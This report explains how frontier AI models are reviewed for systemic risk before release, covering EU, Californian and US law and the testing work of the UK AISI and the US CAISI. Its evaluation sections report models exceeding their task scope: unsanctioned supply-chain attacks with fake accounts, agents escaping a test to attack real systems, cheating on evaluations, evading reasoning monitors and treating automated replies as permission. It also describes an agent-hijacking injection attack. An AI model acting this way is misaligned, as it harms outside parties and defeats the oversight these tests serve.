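# Reviewing systemic risk from AI before release when policy puts competitiveness first

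## What is systemic risk from AI, and what does it mean to review it before release?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, able to write software, answer questions in most fields and carry out tasks on a computer. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these models and sell access to them, and many other firms build products on them. Pre-deployment review is any examination of a model's risks before release, whether by the developer, an outside evaluator or a government. Release means making the model available outside the company, whether to a few selected partners, to the public as a service, or as a file anyone can download.

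Governments are most concerned with reviews that look for systemic risk, the risk of large-scale harm that comes from a model's advanced capabilities or wide reach and can spread through the products and systems built on it. A model that helps strangers shut down hospital computers across a continent poses a systemic risk, whereas one wrong answer to one user does not.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

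The legal definition of systemic risk is in point 65 of *Article 3* of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. It contains several conditions in one sentence, and a made-up case helps to separate them. Suppose a company trains a model that can read a program's code and find security flaws that human experts have missed. Software firms then build the model into thousands of products, from code editors to the support tools of banks and hospitals.

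The list defines "risk" separately, as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so the model can be called risky before any attack occurs.

Next, the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This phrase is the hardest to interpret, and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) considers three readings. If "specific" means that only the best models pose that category of risk, almost nothing qualifies, since older models can also help with hacking. Nearly everything qualifies, including ordinary text generation, if the best models only need to have the capability, even if other models have it too. Under the middle reading, a risk qualifies if it is markedly higher for models at the frontier. The paper would prefer a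 wider definition but concludes that the middle reading best fits the law and the Commission's guidelines. On that reading, the flaw-finding model counts if it finds serious flaws that last year's models could not.

Oddly, this means that a grave risk does not count as systemic if old and new models pose it equally. A model can also drop out of the category when rivals overtake it, even though nothing about the model or its users has changed. The European Commission softens this in its plain-language explanation, accepting that some models below the state of the art may also pose systemic risks, for example through their reach or the software others build around them.

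The third condition is "a significant impact on the Union market". That impact can come from the reach of the models, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The flaw-finder meets the condition in both ways, because thousands of products contain it and attacks on banks and hospitals are easy to foresee. Hacker and his co-authors object to the word "market" because discrimination or damage to public debate may do great harm without appearing in market figures. They argue for reading the word broadly, to include the rights that European law protects within that market.

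Last, the risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". The value chain runs from the model's developer, through the firms that build on the model (the Act calls them downstream providers), to the people who use the results. If the developer has trained the flaw-finder to refuse requests from attackers, and someone discovers a wording that gets round the refusal, the same wording may work in every product built on the model unless the product makers have added their own protections.

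The Act opens with explanatory paragraphs called recitals. According to *Recital 110* in the European Commission's edition, systemic risk grows with a model's capabilities and reach, and also depends on how the developer releases the model and whether users can remove its guardrails. Its examples include lower barriers to chemical and biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, loss of control over a model, and a single event that sets off a chain reaction across a whole city or field of activity.

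### An older meaning and two narrower ones

Bankers and their supervisors used the term "systemic risk" long before AI lawyers did. After the financial crisis, staff of the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board wrote *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) for the G20 governments. It defines systemic risk as a disruption to financial services that starts with damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously hurt the wider economy. The standard example is contagion, in which one bank fails, the banks that lent to it take losses, and their own lenders take fright, spreading the trouble further. Supervisors following the guidance judge how dangerous an institution is by its size, whether others could take over its work, and how closely it is connected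 to the rest of the system.

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, points out how far the AI Act moves from this. A financial cascade starts and spreads inside a connected system. Many of the risks from AI models arise outside, where the model meets society. In the example above no institution has to fail first, and the model may be working exactly as designed when it finds the flaw. What carries the harm is shared dependence: the same model sits underneath many products, so one weakness appears in all of them together. (Finance knows this pattern too. The 2009 guidance mentions clusters of small institutions that matter because they get into distress at the same time.)

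Carey's deeper complaint is that the Act uses "systemic risk" as a stand-in for uncertainty about what these models will do, and leaves companies to decide much of what the term means. He has a point about the evidence, since large-scale AI harm has a short record compared with financial crises. The blurred boundary is a weaker objection, because the 2009 guidance also warned that drawing a sharp line between systemic and non-systemic takes considerable judgement, and supervisors still went on to use the idea.

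California's SB 53 (2025), a transparency law for frontier developers, uses the narrower term "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or escaped the control of its developer or user.

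The Californian test is easier to apply than the European one because it uses numbers, but it doesn't cover harm that builds up over many small incidents. On a plain reading, it also doesn't cover a criminal who asks the flaw-finding model for a way into a hospital network and then runs the attack himself. Expert help counts only for weapons of mass destruction, and the cyberattack clause applies only when no human is meaningfully in charge.

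The federal term is even narrower in subject because it counts only cyber capabilities. In Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump told officials to use a classified process to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The flaw-finder would be an obvious candidate, whether or not it had caused damage, but a model that could guide a beginner through making a pathogen would not qualify if it was poor at hacking.

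### When review can happen

"Before release" sounds like a single moment. In practice a model passes through several, and a reviewer learns something different at each.

The earliest point for review is during training. PPC Land reports in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* that, under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins at "the start of the large pre-training run", the long first phase in which the model learns from a vast amount of data. A reviewer at this point can see the plans, the computing power and half-trained versions of the model. Changing course is easy, but the capabilities that matter may not have appeared yet.

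The next stage is internal use, when the developer's own staff use the finished or nearly finished model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives several reasons for treating this as a separate stage. Companies often run internal versions that comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. The model may also have permissions that no customer gets, such as changing the company's code or launching training runs, and it may help to build its successor. Outsiders see none of this. Internal use may not even have a clear starting date, because a model can go from experiment to daily reliance over months, with small changes each week.

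The law is unsettled on models that companies use internally. California requires large developers to describe how they review risks before using a model "extensively internally", but does not define "extensively". A recital of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, exempts some purely internal uses of a company's own model but treats models with systemic risk differently. Kwon and Casper think the Act would cover most serious internal use through its rules on building a model into a working system, though no one has tested this. They also concede that a badly drawn line would burden ordinary research.

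The third point is access for selected partners. In a staged release, a developer first gives the model to vetted users, such as power grid operators, and widens access as evidence comes in. The review in the US order happens just before this step. Giving a copy to an outside tester is different, and under California's law it does not count as deployment if testing is the main purpose.

Most existing rules focus on the moment a developer releases a model to the public as a service. The AI Act attaches many duties to "placing on the market", the first time a provider makes a model available in the Union, and in *Recital 114* the legislators single out the period before that moment for model evaluations. In California, developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model. Releasing a model as a service leaves the developer with a good deal of control,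 because the model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, and users only send requests and receive answers. If something goes wrong, the developer can close accounts, add filters or switch the model off, but it cannot make a flaw secret again once the model has revealed it.

Publishing the weights removes that control. Weights are the numbers that training sets inside the model. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can copy the model, run it where nobody is watching, and retrain it so that it no longer refuses anything. The AI Act defines the recall of an AI system as getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A developer can do none of these to copies on strangers' machines. Releasing a safer version later does not help either, because the people who pose the most risk will keep the old one. The review before publication is therefore the last at which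 a decision not to release has full effect. Theft of unreleased weights has the same result as publication, which is one reason California requires large developers to describe how they secure them.

### Four powers of a reviewer

A reviewer's influence depends as much on what it may do as on when. Four powers are worth keeping apart.

The weakest power is to require developers to report to the government. In California, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. *Recital 115* of the EU AI Act similarly says that providers should report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay.

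A reviewer with the power to inspect documents can read the evidence behind a developer's summary, such as test results, methods and logs. Kwon and Casper show why this power matters. Regulators in California, and in New York under a similar law, receive summaries of internal risk assessments and have no independent technical means of checking them. In the EU, developers must submit a detailed report on a model when they place it on the market. But for a model that stays inside the company, regulators get mainly a high-level description of the company's safety process.

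A reviewer with the power to test works directly with the model. Under the US order, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would make testing compulsory and let the Department of Energy obtain code, training data and weights on request.

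The strongest power is to stop a release or withdraw a model afterwards. Its fullest form is preclearance, a rule that no one may release a model until an authority has approved it. The US order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises preclearance. Stopping a model after release is a separate matter, and *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that the same administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

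Officials may be unable to use a strong power if they lack a weaker one. Under the 2025 bill, they could demand a model's weights, but only from a developer they already knew to be covered, and they would have no reason to ask about a model that never left the developer's custody. The bill's ban on deployment would not cover such a model either, because the bill defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody. The answers to the questions that follow describe who holds each of these four powers, over which models, and at what stage.

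### Two ways of judging a review

Safety-focused policymakers judge AI oversight first by whether it prevents harm, and they accept some delay or cost to prevent it. The main reason for this approach is that each firm has an incentive to manage its own risk and return, but not the damage its failure would do to everyone else. The 2009 guidance gives the same reason for supervising banks. The case for reviewing AI before release is stronger when some of that damage would be irreversible.

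Policymakers who put competitiveness first judge oversight mainly by its effect on domestic innovation and the country's lead in AI, and they prefer voluntary or lighter duties. Their main reason is that delay also does harm. Slower release holds back useful products and defensive tools, and it may let a rival country whose developers face no such review take the lead. In the US order, the government refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation" and claims that advanced AI makes the nation stronger.

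The labels describe priorities, and few governments have only one. Article 1 of the European Union's AI Act lists both a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights and support for innovation. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to track serious risks at the frontier while "avoiding burdening smaller companies". The American order also combines these aims, but starts from competitiveness. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, Trump pulled an earlier version amid concerns that it could hinder US competitiveness. The order he signed still invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release.

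## What does a test before release examine, and what can it miss?

Nobody can tell what a frontier model can do by reading its weights, so a government that gets a model before release has to give it tasks and observe the results. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do in a dangerous field, often with its safeguards switched off. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, or AISI) does this work and reports testing more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years of research. The American counterpart is a centre in the Commerce Department, called CAISI until autumn 2026 and CAISSI since. NIST, the standards institute that houses it, reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

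### The steps of an evaluation

An evaluation starts with a harm that officials fear, such as a criminal using a model to take over a company's network. Evaluators work out which skills the attack needs and build tasks that require them. Early cyber tests relied on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model breaks into one small system and retrieves a hidden piece of text. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that these puzzles are too simple and unrealistic, and that they poorly represent the monitoring a real defender would have. So AISI now also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with several operating systems and a realistic layout.

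Both institutes rely on voluntary agreements for access to models, and developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. This helps because evaluators can't tell whether a model that refuses every hacking request could have carried out the attack. The refusals also may not last, since users find ways round them.

Elicitation means getting a model to show all it can do, and it takes effort and money. A model reads and writes text in small chunks called tokens, and a token budget limits how long it can keep trying. The evaluator also supplies a scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands and see the results. A small token budget or a poorly designed scaffold produces a low score that is a poor measure of the model's ability.

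Evaluators test the safeguards separately, by leaving the protections on and trying to break them. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a July 2025 test in which CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. The team found two security flaws that a test of the bare model would have missed. The flaws at first looked useless because other protections blocked their use, but the team then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, which plants instructions in material that the agent reads as it works. The full attack succeeded about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computers that the agent had access to in that session and impersonate the user on other websites.

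Evaluators next compare the results with a threshold, which is sometimes human performance. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 48% on AISI's chemistry questions and 38% on its biology questions. Models have far surpassed the biology score, though AISI warns that knowledge alone is a long way from the help a trained researcher can give in a laboratory. Companies also set their own thresholds. OpenAI concluded that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cyber capabilities after Astra built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a web page file. The model had also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary account full control.

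Finally, the institute tells the developer what it found. In the American system, experts from other agencies may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST describes the resulting product improvements as voluntary, so the developer decides whether to fix a flaw, hold the model back or release it as it is.

### Claude Mythos Preview attacks a simulated company

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. AISI tested it mainly on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to do this. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model got ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, and started with access to the network. It completed all 32 steps in three attempts, which no model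 had done before, and averaged 22 steps across the ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Mythos Preview did not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which includes the kind of computers that run industrial machinery. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be chance, because ten attempts is a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 45% would succeed three or fewer times in ten about a quarter of the time, and six or more times about as often. Finishing Cooling Tower is better evidence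 of improvement, because no model had done so before.

The results show that Mythos Preview could attack a small, weakly defended network by itself once a person had pointed it at the target and given it a way in. They don't show that it could successfully attack a well-defended company, because the test range had no defenders watching, lacked common security tools, and didn't penalize the model for setting off alarms.

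Sceptics also point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch did not lead to a catastrophe, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the public evidence. This is a good reason not to treat a test score as a forecast. It is weaker as evidence that the cyber ability is missing, because safeguards on the public version, alert defenders or a lack of skilled criminals could also explain why no catastrophe followed.

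### GPT-6 Astra attacks targets outside its task

AISI also used GPT-6 Astra to test whether a capable model would stay within the limits of its task. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave the model difficult cybersecurity challenges and watched for attacks on outsiders. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker reaches a target by putting malicious code into software that other people rely on. The team chose this scenario because models had recently attacked real open-source projects during evaluations.

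AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes simulated attacks that could not reach any real system. The testers used Petri, a tool in which other language models simulate the whole environment and make up the response to every command. They also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

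Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). It created fake identities, made harmless contributions to a project before the malicious one, and posted comments from fake accounts disputing accurate security reviews. Astra often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, the attacks became rarer but did not stop.

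The comparison between the three models is the most useful part, because the newest one misbehaved far more often. The 29.2% figure comes from hard challenges with the filters off and only imaginary targets, so it does not estimate how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary use. The figures on Astra's reasoning need even more care, because Souly and colleagues took them from the ten scenarios in which it had misbehaved most often in early testing.

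OpenAI, however, says that across its alignment evaluations, Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be true if Astra behaves better in most situations and worse in a few hard ones. The hard situations matter more to a reviewer of systemic risk, and an average can hide worse behavior in them.

### Too little time

Building a good test can take much longer than the 30 days of early access under the US order. AISI spent five months building its hardest range, Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. An evaluator who receives a new model therefore has to rely mostly on existing tests, even if they are poorly suited to what is new about it.

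Tests also take time to run, and although evaluators can run many copies at once, someone still has to check what the models did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to solve Zero Energy, so an evaluator who stopped every run after a day would have recorded at least half of those successes as failures. Token limits can hide a capability in the same way. In AISI's set of shorter cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 fell short on one of the six longest under a tight token cap, but solved it on every attempt once the testers lifted the cap.

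The model also keeps changing while the evaluators work. The stronger May results for Mythos Preview came from a later version of a model AISI had already reported on, so an accurate review can describe a slightly different model from the one customers will get.

Evaluators can partly address what a test before release misses. AISI has published a tool called optstop, which ends test runs where the estimate is already precise and continues them where it is uncertain. AISI also tests later checkpoints, and CAISI's agreements allow assessment after release as well as before.

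### Models that notice the test

A test environment can contain clues about who is running the test. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and tried to keep the agent from learning where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred a human operator's identity and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

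A test understates the danger if a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested, and may overstate the danger if the model attacks because it believes the victims are imaginary. Souly and her colleagues think awareness of being tested may explain some of what Astra did, but they don't think it removes the concern.

Good evidence supports their caution. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people during an AISI evaluation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the test and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other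 companies. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the setting a simulation.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Evaluators can look for signs of test awareness in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This helps only while the written reasoning reflects what drives the behaviour, and OpenAI found that Astra could evade the company's monitors of this reasoning when testers instructed it to. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it could.

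Scores can also be too high. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the answer by exploiting the test passes without using the skill the evaluators meant to measure, so they need to read the record of its steps as well as the score.

### Tests that models have outgrown

METR, a research non-profit, measures AI progress with time horizons, and AISI uses the same method for cyber tasks. Evaluators record or estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then run the model on all the tasks. The time horizon is the task length at which the model's success rate falls to a chosen level, which is 80% for AISI. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, given 2.5 million tokens per task.

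The method works only if the model fails at some of the longer tasks. AISI's longest task takes a human 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the token cap. When the success rate never drops, evaluators can estimate the horizon only by extrapolating beyond the data. METR ran into the same limit. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it placed an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. These results show that the model is very capable at such tasks, but not how far beyond 16 hours its horizon extends or how quickly its reliability falls as tasks get longer.

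The trend in the cyber horizon is easier to see than its latest value. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a task four times as long as today's best model can handle will be within reach in a little over nine months.

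AISI responded by building harder ranges. Zero Energy had stronger security controls and no planted way in, and the institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both models had done so in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a cost of $168. Because success rose from no runs to every completed run in one generation, the range can now do little to distinguish the strongest models except by their speed and cost.

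Even this harder test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The network had automated protection but no security staff, the testers had turned off some Windows defences for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber defence agency, cautioned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

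Tests against real products leave more room to measure improvement in highly capable models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which a private evaluator gave models objectives to achieve against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra improved substantially on the easy, medium and hard challenges but solved none in the "Elite" group.

### Harm that appears only in wide use

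Some failures are so rare that a test before release will probably miss them. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every million requests. A test of 1,000 requests has about a one in a thousand chance of catching it, but a service that handles 100 million requests a day will produce it about 100 times daily. Tests can also miss harms that depend on the people and products around the model, because evaluators test the model without them.

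There is much less measured evidence on how safely agents act in the real world than on hacking. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing this. In the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), he gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Evaluators used to check whether the booking was correct, so they could miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. The same report mentions an agent that sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Thousands of agents sending false tips could overwhelm a police force, and a test of a single agent would not show that.

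AISI studies some of these effects in research that is not tied to model releases. It has analysed 177,000 tools for AI agents to learn what people use agents for, and has run large experiments on how chatbots persuade people. Evaluators can use this work to choose which scenarios to test next, but they cannot use it to clear a particular model before launch, because people have not started using that model yet.

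### Harm during the test

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, disclosed that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations. The agents harmed outsiders while OpenAI was still testing, so a review timed to release would have come too late to prevent the harm.

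Government evaluators can cause the same problem. On 28 July AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine cyber test. It had run one challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

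The test's set-up explains much of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the unsanctioned actions, says the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet. AISI had provided internet access so that the agents could download tools and work as a human attacker would. It had also disabled the cyber classifiers. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in these conditions attacked real targets.

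Live internet access makes a test more realistic, but a mistake can then affect people outside it. A full simulation protects those people but gives the model more signs that its environment isn't real. AISI has since strengthened its sandboxing and monitoring, on the principle that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. OpenAI now says that a model with Astra's cyber capabilities needs safeguards during development as well as before deployment. To check those safeguards in time, a reviewer has to examine how the company runs its own tests, months before it sets a release date.

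## How did the American and British testing institutes change when their governments changed priorities?

Two small government offices, one American and one British, did most of the official testing described so far. In 2025 both governments changed what they wanted from AI policy. The effects are easier to see in the American office, which has had three names in three years but has kept its basic job of testing unreleased models.

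The Biden administration set up the American institute as the AI Safety Institute after an executive order in 2023. Leading companies volunteered to share details of their models with it, and it has had testing partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Congress never wrote the institute into law, so the next administration could change its mandate without new legislation.

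### A new name and a new mandate

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". He then promised that commercial AI would remain "secure to our national security standards". In an opinion piece the next day, Carvao (2025) called this language somewhat contradictory and interpreted the change as a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation.

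The tasks listed in the same statement are a better guide to the new mandate, and a government focused on safety could have assigned all of them. Lutnick told the centre to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security. It would also write AI security guidelines with the rest of NIST and develop test methods with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies.

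Other tasks came from competitiveness policy. The centre was to assess AI from rival countries, including any hidden backdoors, and to track how widely people adopt foreign systems and who is ahead. It was also to represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. That last task is awkward for a testing body, because an evaluator who finds a serious danger in an American model gives foreign regulators a reason to write the rules that the same office is supposed to argue against.

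Lutnick also told evaluators to focus on "demonstrable risks", and named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In these fields, a tester can give a model a task and watch the model do it. He did not name loss of control over a model or harms that appear only when millions of people use it, both of which are harder to demonstrate in advance. But he introduced his three examples with "such as", which leaves room for other subjects, and he did not forbid any.

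Some observers thought little had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, MacKenzie described the change as a continuation of the core mission under a new name. The centre's work over the next year mostly supports that view. It published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and asked for public comment on how to deploy AI agents securely.

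The administration then expanded the centre's role. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, it put CAISI in charge of national security assessments of models and made it part of a wider "AI evaluations ecosystem". It also told regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI systems, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports. These instructions strongly suggest that the administration still wanted models to be examined.

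### From two developers to five

In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated theirs to match Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan, so all five companies now gave the government early access to their models. NIST said the agreements also support testing in classified environments, which goes beyond the unclassified evaluations in Lutnick's list.

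The number of developers with agreements rose from two to five under an administration that had promised to free innovators from regulation. This is the best evidence that competitiveness policy and government testing can coexist. The count of more than 40 completed evaluations is less informative because it is a running total with no breakdown by year. Testing could have slowed after the renaming or surged just before the announcement.

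Access also doesn't guarantee the centre any influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis from mid-2026, points out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. Its example is the government's decision to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after release. CAISI's director reportedly received a briefing on what the technology could do, and his staff appear to have tested the model days earlier. But the decision came out of a struggle between presidential advisers and business leaders, and the evaluations seem to have had little effect on it.

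### Two directors leave and the reports stop

The centre lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, held the job for four days in April. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take it. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post reported that Burns lost the job once the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was in a bitter dispute with the company, which had refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. The explanation is plausible and several outlets give it, but no official has done so publicly.

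His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed this on the record without giving a reason, Reuters reported in *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*. A department official later indicated that the appointment had been interim from the start, according to Bennet (2026) in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. If so, Fall's exit is weak evidence of a quarrel, and the long period without a permanent director is more significant. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, became acting director and was still doing both jobs in November.

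The centre lost more of its usefulness to the public when it stopped publishing. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop issuing its model assessments while the government put Executive Order 14409 into effect, according to unnamed people quoted in a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They also said that White House officials had made the centre take down its announcement of the three new agreements.

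Accounts of who told the centre to stop publishing its research, and why, therefore rest on anonymous sources, but the halt itself is easier to establish. In November the Associated Press reported it as fact and said that Congress had begun in August to ask why. By early August the White House had reportedly met its deadline for a voluntary testing framework under the order. Even if officials meant the halt to be temporary, the reports had still not resumed three months later.

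CAISI kept testing models internally and working with other agencies, so the government still had the information that everyone else lost. Outsiders need published methods as well as results, because a score means little without them. Readers could judge the significance of Britain's results for Mythos Preview only because AISI disclosed that its simulated network had no defenders. There is a reasonable case for withholding some details, since a report that describes a weakness in a model's safeguards can help people who want to exploit it. That would justify removing the dangerous passages or delaying a report until the developer has fixed the flaw, but it is a poor reason to publish nothing for months.

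The centre is also short of money. It receives $10 million a year and, according to Transformer, has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund spread over two years, for a total of about $15 million in 2026.

### Moving closer to the White House

In autumn 2026 the centre got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI, and NIST now uses it as the title of its AI topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017). A reported change in who supervises the staff matters more than the new name.

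The news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director. The story cited an unnamed White House official, and CNA carried a Reuters summary of it on 12 October. A senior Commerce official, also unnamed, said that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to help manage the centre.

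In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts are consistent, but "informally report" describes a looser arrangement than a transfer. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI.

Critics of the arrangement fear that officials will alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. The track records of the people in charge offer little reassurance. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross then led, also controls documents about the voluntary testing framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the office declined to give key documents to a nonprofit, Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement they had reached in September after a freedom-of-information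 lawsuit.

People who favour the move say it would give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House official quoted in October argued that poor coordination with Commerce showed why the centre's leaders should sit nearer to the people making decisions. This argument is serious because an accurate test protects nobody if those people ignore it, and CAISI had technical knowledge but little say when the government restricted Mythos and Fable.

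The centre also lost little independence by moving, because it had little to begin with. When it was still in the Commerce Department, the White House could already remove a director after four days and halt publication. Formal distance gave the evaluators little protection, but losing it is unlikely to make them bolder. The promised money depends on Congress, and no increase had appeared by November.

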